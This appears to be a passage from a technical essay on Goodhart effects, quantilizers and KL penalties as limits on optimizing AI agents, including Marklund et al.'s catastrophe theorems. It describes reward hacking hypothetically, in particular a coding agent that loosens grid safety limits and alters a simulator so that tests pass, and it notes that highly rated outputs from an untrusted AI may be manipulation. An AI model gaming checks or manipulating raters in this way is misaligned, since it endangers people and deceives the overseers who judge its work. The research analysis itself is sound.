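They illustrate the difference with two schoolchildren. One wants his mother to think he is working hard, so he benefits from any trick that makes her think so. The other wants to work hard, so he gains nothing by fooling himself. He may walk away from a conversation about video games before class because he expects it to distract him. Similarly, an agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid ideas that are likely to mislead it.

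In one sketch, such an agent starts with a plan to do nothing. It samples five changes, adopts the first that seems to improve the result, and repeats until no sampled change helps.

Critics reply that an agent that picks the best of three plans gets nearly all its ability from whatever generated them, since the choice takes only 0.43 nats. A weak generator leaves the agent not very capable, while a strong one has already selected the plans heavily, so the agent is safe only if that selection favored the right things. Repeated choices also add up to strong selection. Picking the best of five changes takes 0.81 nats, and doing so for 20 rounds takes about 16.

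The values themselves might also be subtly wrong. Proponents answer that an agent that prefers pink diamonds and one that prefers white diamonds would both make diamonds, whereas an agent that wants high ratings for its diamond plans might make none. So the disagreement is partly about what kinds of errors training produces. The proponents' argument is strong if training usually produces a slightly different version of the intended value, but much weaker if it often produces a value that matches the intended one only in familiar situations. Both sides rely mainly on thought experiments.

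Even if shard theory is right about the finished agent, it doesn't remove the Goodhart effects of training. Best-of-n is a selection procedure with no goals, yet true reward still falls when n gets large enough. Reinforcement learning against a reward model likewise favors whatever behavior scores highly, whether or not the agent wants a high score. Shard theory's proponents agree that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal, but if developers shape an agent with a flawed reward, they are still optimizing a proxy.

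If an optimizer learns an approximation to the proxy and then optimizes the approximation, the gap between the two could cause a further Goodhart effect. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggested studying this kind of optimizer.

### Four conditions for the bounds

The bounds protect true reward only if the base policy is safe, the distance measure reflects the changes that matter, errors are rare under the base policy, and the limit applies to the whole course of action. Optimizing only moderately doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

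Taylor et al. identify the base policy as the main problem with quantilizers. It has to be safe to sample from, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. A policy that imitates people is the obvious choice, but Cohen and colleagues showed that an imitator can give some probability to things people never do. An agent guided by many values has no designated base policy. The closest equivalent is its plan generator, which keeps changing as the agent learns.

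Effort is a poor measure of distance because an agent could consider very few plans, use almost no computing power, and still run a one-line command that deletes a company's database. Taylor et al. suggest penalizing displays of high intelligence in a way that makes an agent finish quickly and waste little. This penalty might rule out elaborate schemes, but it wouldn't rule out the short command.

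Moderate optimization also fails when errors are common. If a reward model gives its top scores to wrong programs, as several did for Python problems, even the mildest selection lowers accuracy.

The last condition matters most for agents with long tasks. An agent that accepts a good-enough action at each step can still drift far from its base policy, because small preferences compound over the steps.

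### The cost of a rare result

These conditions get harder to meet as tasks get more ambitious. Suppose the base policy achieves some result with probability p, and a new policy achieves it with probability a. Grouping all outputs into successes and failures can't increase the KL divergence, so the new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at least

kl(a, p) = a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

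At a = 1 the second term vanishes, which leaves log(1/p), the cost of sampling only from the base policy's successes.

| Chance that the base policy succeeds | Nats needed to succeed half the time | Nats needed to succeed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.7 | 20.7 |

A KL budget large enough for an agent to always solve a problem that the base policy solves one time in a thousand is also large enough for it to always cause any disaster that the base policy causes one time in a thousand. The proxy determines which outcomes the agent pursues, because the KL budget limits only how far it moves from the base policy.

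A quantilizer does better, because it multiplies the base policy's risk of disaster by at most 1/p. If that risk is one in a million and p is one in a thousand, the new risk is at most 0.1%. If both are one in a million, the bound is 100%, which is useless. Quantilizing is safe when the base policy succeeds much more often than it causes a disaster, which might not be true for the most ambitious tasks.

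In the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one speaker argues that most plans that might cure cancer would involve acquiring resources and choosing actions for their consequences. On this view, an agent that picks a workable plan at random is likely to pick one that seeks resources, even though it isn't maximizing anything.

The argument relies on counting plans on an imagined list, but a quantilizer samples from a base policy. If the base policy imitates people, most of its attempts to cure cancer would resemble ordinary medical research. Its successes might too, unless such research could almost never work in a single attempt, in which case the few successes might be mostly unusual plans. Nobody has measured which is the case.

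*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers an extreme case in which people try to get AI safety research from an AI they don't trust. They sample random 10,000-bit strings and keep one that a human rater scores highly. The base policy is harmless because nearly every string is gibberish. But if one string in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ gets a high rating, selecting one takes 693 nats of KL divergence from the base policy. The highly rated strings could be excellent proposals or skilled manipulation, and the fact that typical strings are harmless is no evidence of which they are.

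The essay advises anyone relying on such a plan to have a reason to think the evaluator's errors are light-tailed, a reason to think that training on feedback differs in an important way from selecting for high ratings, or an argument that the dependence between error and quality will help.

An agent needs less KL divergence to get good results when its base policy is more capable. Suppose a task requires 100 correct choices in a row, with four options each time. Succeeding reliably takes 139 nats if the base policy chooses at random, and 4.6 if it is a trained policy that already succeeds 1% of the time. But the training that makes the policy competent may also make harmful results much more likely than they were under the random policy, so the same few nats could be enough to produce those too.

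### When maximizing leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the opposite extreme, an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. It contains some information about the true reward, which lies between −1 and 1 for every outcome.

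Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. The first knows nothing about its environment or people's preferences, so it does little good or harm. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will probably just fall over. The second knows everything about its environment but maximizes an arbitrary reward, so it could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the first agent gets far more true reward than the second, and they call a result catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold between the two.

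Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, people keep running the grid as they do now. Suppose its proxy rewards fewer outages and better results on simulated safety tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, a capable agent could loosen the safety limits that trigger them and alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid would look more reliable while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew. Designers could forbid this once they noticed it, but they can't list every such possibility in advance.

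Theorem 1 gives the least information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward. With base-2 logarithms, so that the answer is in bits, it is

(1/p_att) · kl(v, b).

Here kl is the function used for rare results, and v is the safety threshold. The benchmark b is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability p_att is the largest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any particular outcome.

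Dividing by p_att makes the requirement large. The designers specify the proxy before the agent learns which outcomes are possible, so naming one safe outcome isn't enough. If each outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the designers need to include about a million separate fallback options in the proxy, and the proxy must rank a safe one first in whichever environment the agent faces.

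For example, let v be 0.5 and b be 0.01, so that kl(v, b) is 2.3 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. If it is one in a trillion, the proxy needs at least about 0.3 terabytes. Lowering b to one in a million raises kl(v, b) only to 9 bits.

A comparison label carries at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the largest experiment by Aouad and colleagues would not meet even the smaller requirement on their own. However, a reward model built on a language model also has information about human preferences from the language model's training text, which counts toward the requirement.

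Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger requirements for the coding agent. Writing down one full history of its future observations might take terabytes, and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of histories. But the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to pick out a safe history, which is far smaller than the number needed to write one down unless safe histories are extremely rare. If one in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits.

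The theorem also assumes that outcomes' true rewards are independent, so knowing that one outcome is bad gives no information about a nearly identical one. Theorem 2 relaxes this by dividing outcomes into groups that share the same true reward. The formula stays the same, except that p_att becomes the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement remains enormous because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same environments.

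The amount of information the proxy needs depends on that last step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each possible in one environment in a million. If they are all possible in the same environments, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. If each is possible independently of the others, at least one is possible in 63% of environments, and the requirement falls to 3.7 bits. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes, so the theorem shows how maximizing could be catastrophic but not how much information a safe proxy needs in practice.

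It also covers only agents that maximize a score for outcomes. Training an agent to imitate people's actions, for instance, falls outside it.

### Finding the right limit

Marklund and colleagues then limit the agent with a KL penalty. The base policy picks at random among the best policies available to someone with no information, and the optimized policy is its exponential tilt. Their Theorem 3, Goldilocks' Law, assumes only that some of those uninformed policies earn more true reward than others in some environments. Then, for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing at most that amount, combined with some λ > 0, gives more true reward than any uninformed policy.

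The theorem guarantees that some small step of optimization raises average true reward, but it doesn't give the size of the step or of the gain. Its proof constructs a proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent normal noise, then shows that average true reward has a positive slope at λ = 0, which is the covariance identity at the base policy. This is much weaker than the abstract's description of the result as constraining capabilities by the right amount and getting valuable outcomes.

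The gain in true reward can be tiny. Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the uninformed policies, and the proxy is one hundredth of the true reward plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then about 0.001. If both are roughly normal, one nat of optimization raises true reward by 0.00014 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The theorem also assumes a free choice of proxy, whereas developers have to use the one they have. If their proxy is negatively correlated with true reward among the base policy's outputs, as with the reward models that preferred wrong programs, the first step of optimization lowers true reward. The argument that ignorance makes the starting point safe also doesn't apply to a pretrained language model, which knows a great deal about people and computers.

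In principle, developers can find the right limit by rating the current policy's outputs during optimization and stopping when the covariance between score and rating reaches zero. But ruling out an exploit rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 rated outputs with no exploits.

The right limit on optimization also depends on how bad the rare outputs are. In the earlier exploit example, the best λ was 1.93. If the exploits had a true reward of −50 instead of −5, the covariance would already be slightly negative at λ = 0, and any optimization would lower true reward. A small sample of base-policy outputs probably wouldn't distinguish the two cases. For agents that could cause a disaster, it isn't acceptable to find the limit by experimenting until true reward falls.

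Marklund and colleagues propose updating the objective while the agent works, though their theorems don't cover this. The designers could give feedback on what they see, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings.

They also leave open whether their results apply to most current AI systems, which developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning. Once deployed, such a system isn't explicitly maximizing anything, but it might behave as if it were. Shard theorists and their critics disagree about much the same question.

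### KL penalties in recent training

Developers have become less consistent about limiting KL divergence from the base policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some also use a KL penalty when they train reasoning models on answers that a computer can check, without a reward model. But many projects have dropped it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo performed well without the penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported large improvements.

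The survey gives two reasons for leaving out the KL penalty. In experiments by the Open-Reasoner-Zero team, the penalty kept answers from getting longer, and reasoning models improve partly by writing more. The Skywork-OR1 team found that with the penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's KL divergence from its starting point fell toward zero and its score on a mathematics competition leveled off.

The log(1/p) KL divergence needed to make a rare outcome certain helps explain the effect on length. Suppose a base policy has a 0.1% chance of ending its answer at each token, so that its answers average 1,000 tokens. About one answer in 22,000 reaches 10,000 tokens, and a policy whose answers are always that long has a KL divergence of at least about 10 nats from the base policy. A KL penalty discourages this whether the extra text is useful reasoning or padding.

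Dropping the penalty also has drawbacks. *APO* (2025) compares training with and without it for a model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model scored higher on a visual mathematics test at most points in training, but its performance was less stable and it scored consistently lower on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes this to the model losing earlier knowledge as it moved away from its starting point.

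*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when correctness is verifiable, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. This is a good argument for arithmetic, where passing the check is nearly the same as being right. It is weaker for software, where a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and for agents that can change the tests.

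The KL penalty still seems to matter in RLHF. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward that any policy can get at each KL divergence and finds that best-of-n comes close to this limit throughout. It also reports that smaller KL penalties were associated with more reward hacking. All of this work concerns open models and research experiments, so it provides little evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their largest models.

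A KL penalty may not keep a model near a trusted distribution. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO runs that penalize divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. The penalty is meant to keep training stable, and without it the runs collapsed when the agent received a reward only at the end of a task. Because the reference policy moves with the model, the penalty does not limit the total distance from the starting policy. If the scores are normally distributed and 100 updates each move the policy 0.02 nats in the same direction, it ends up 200 nats from where it started.
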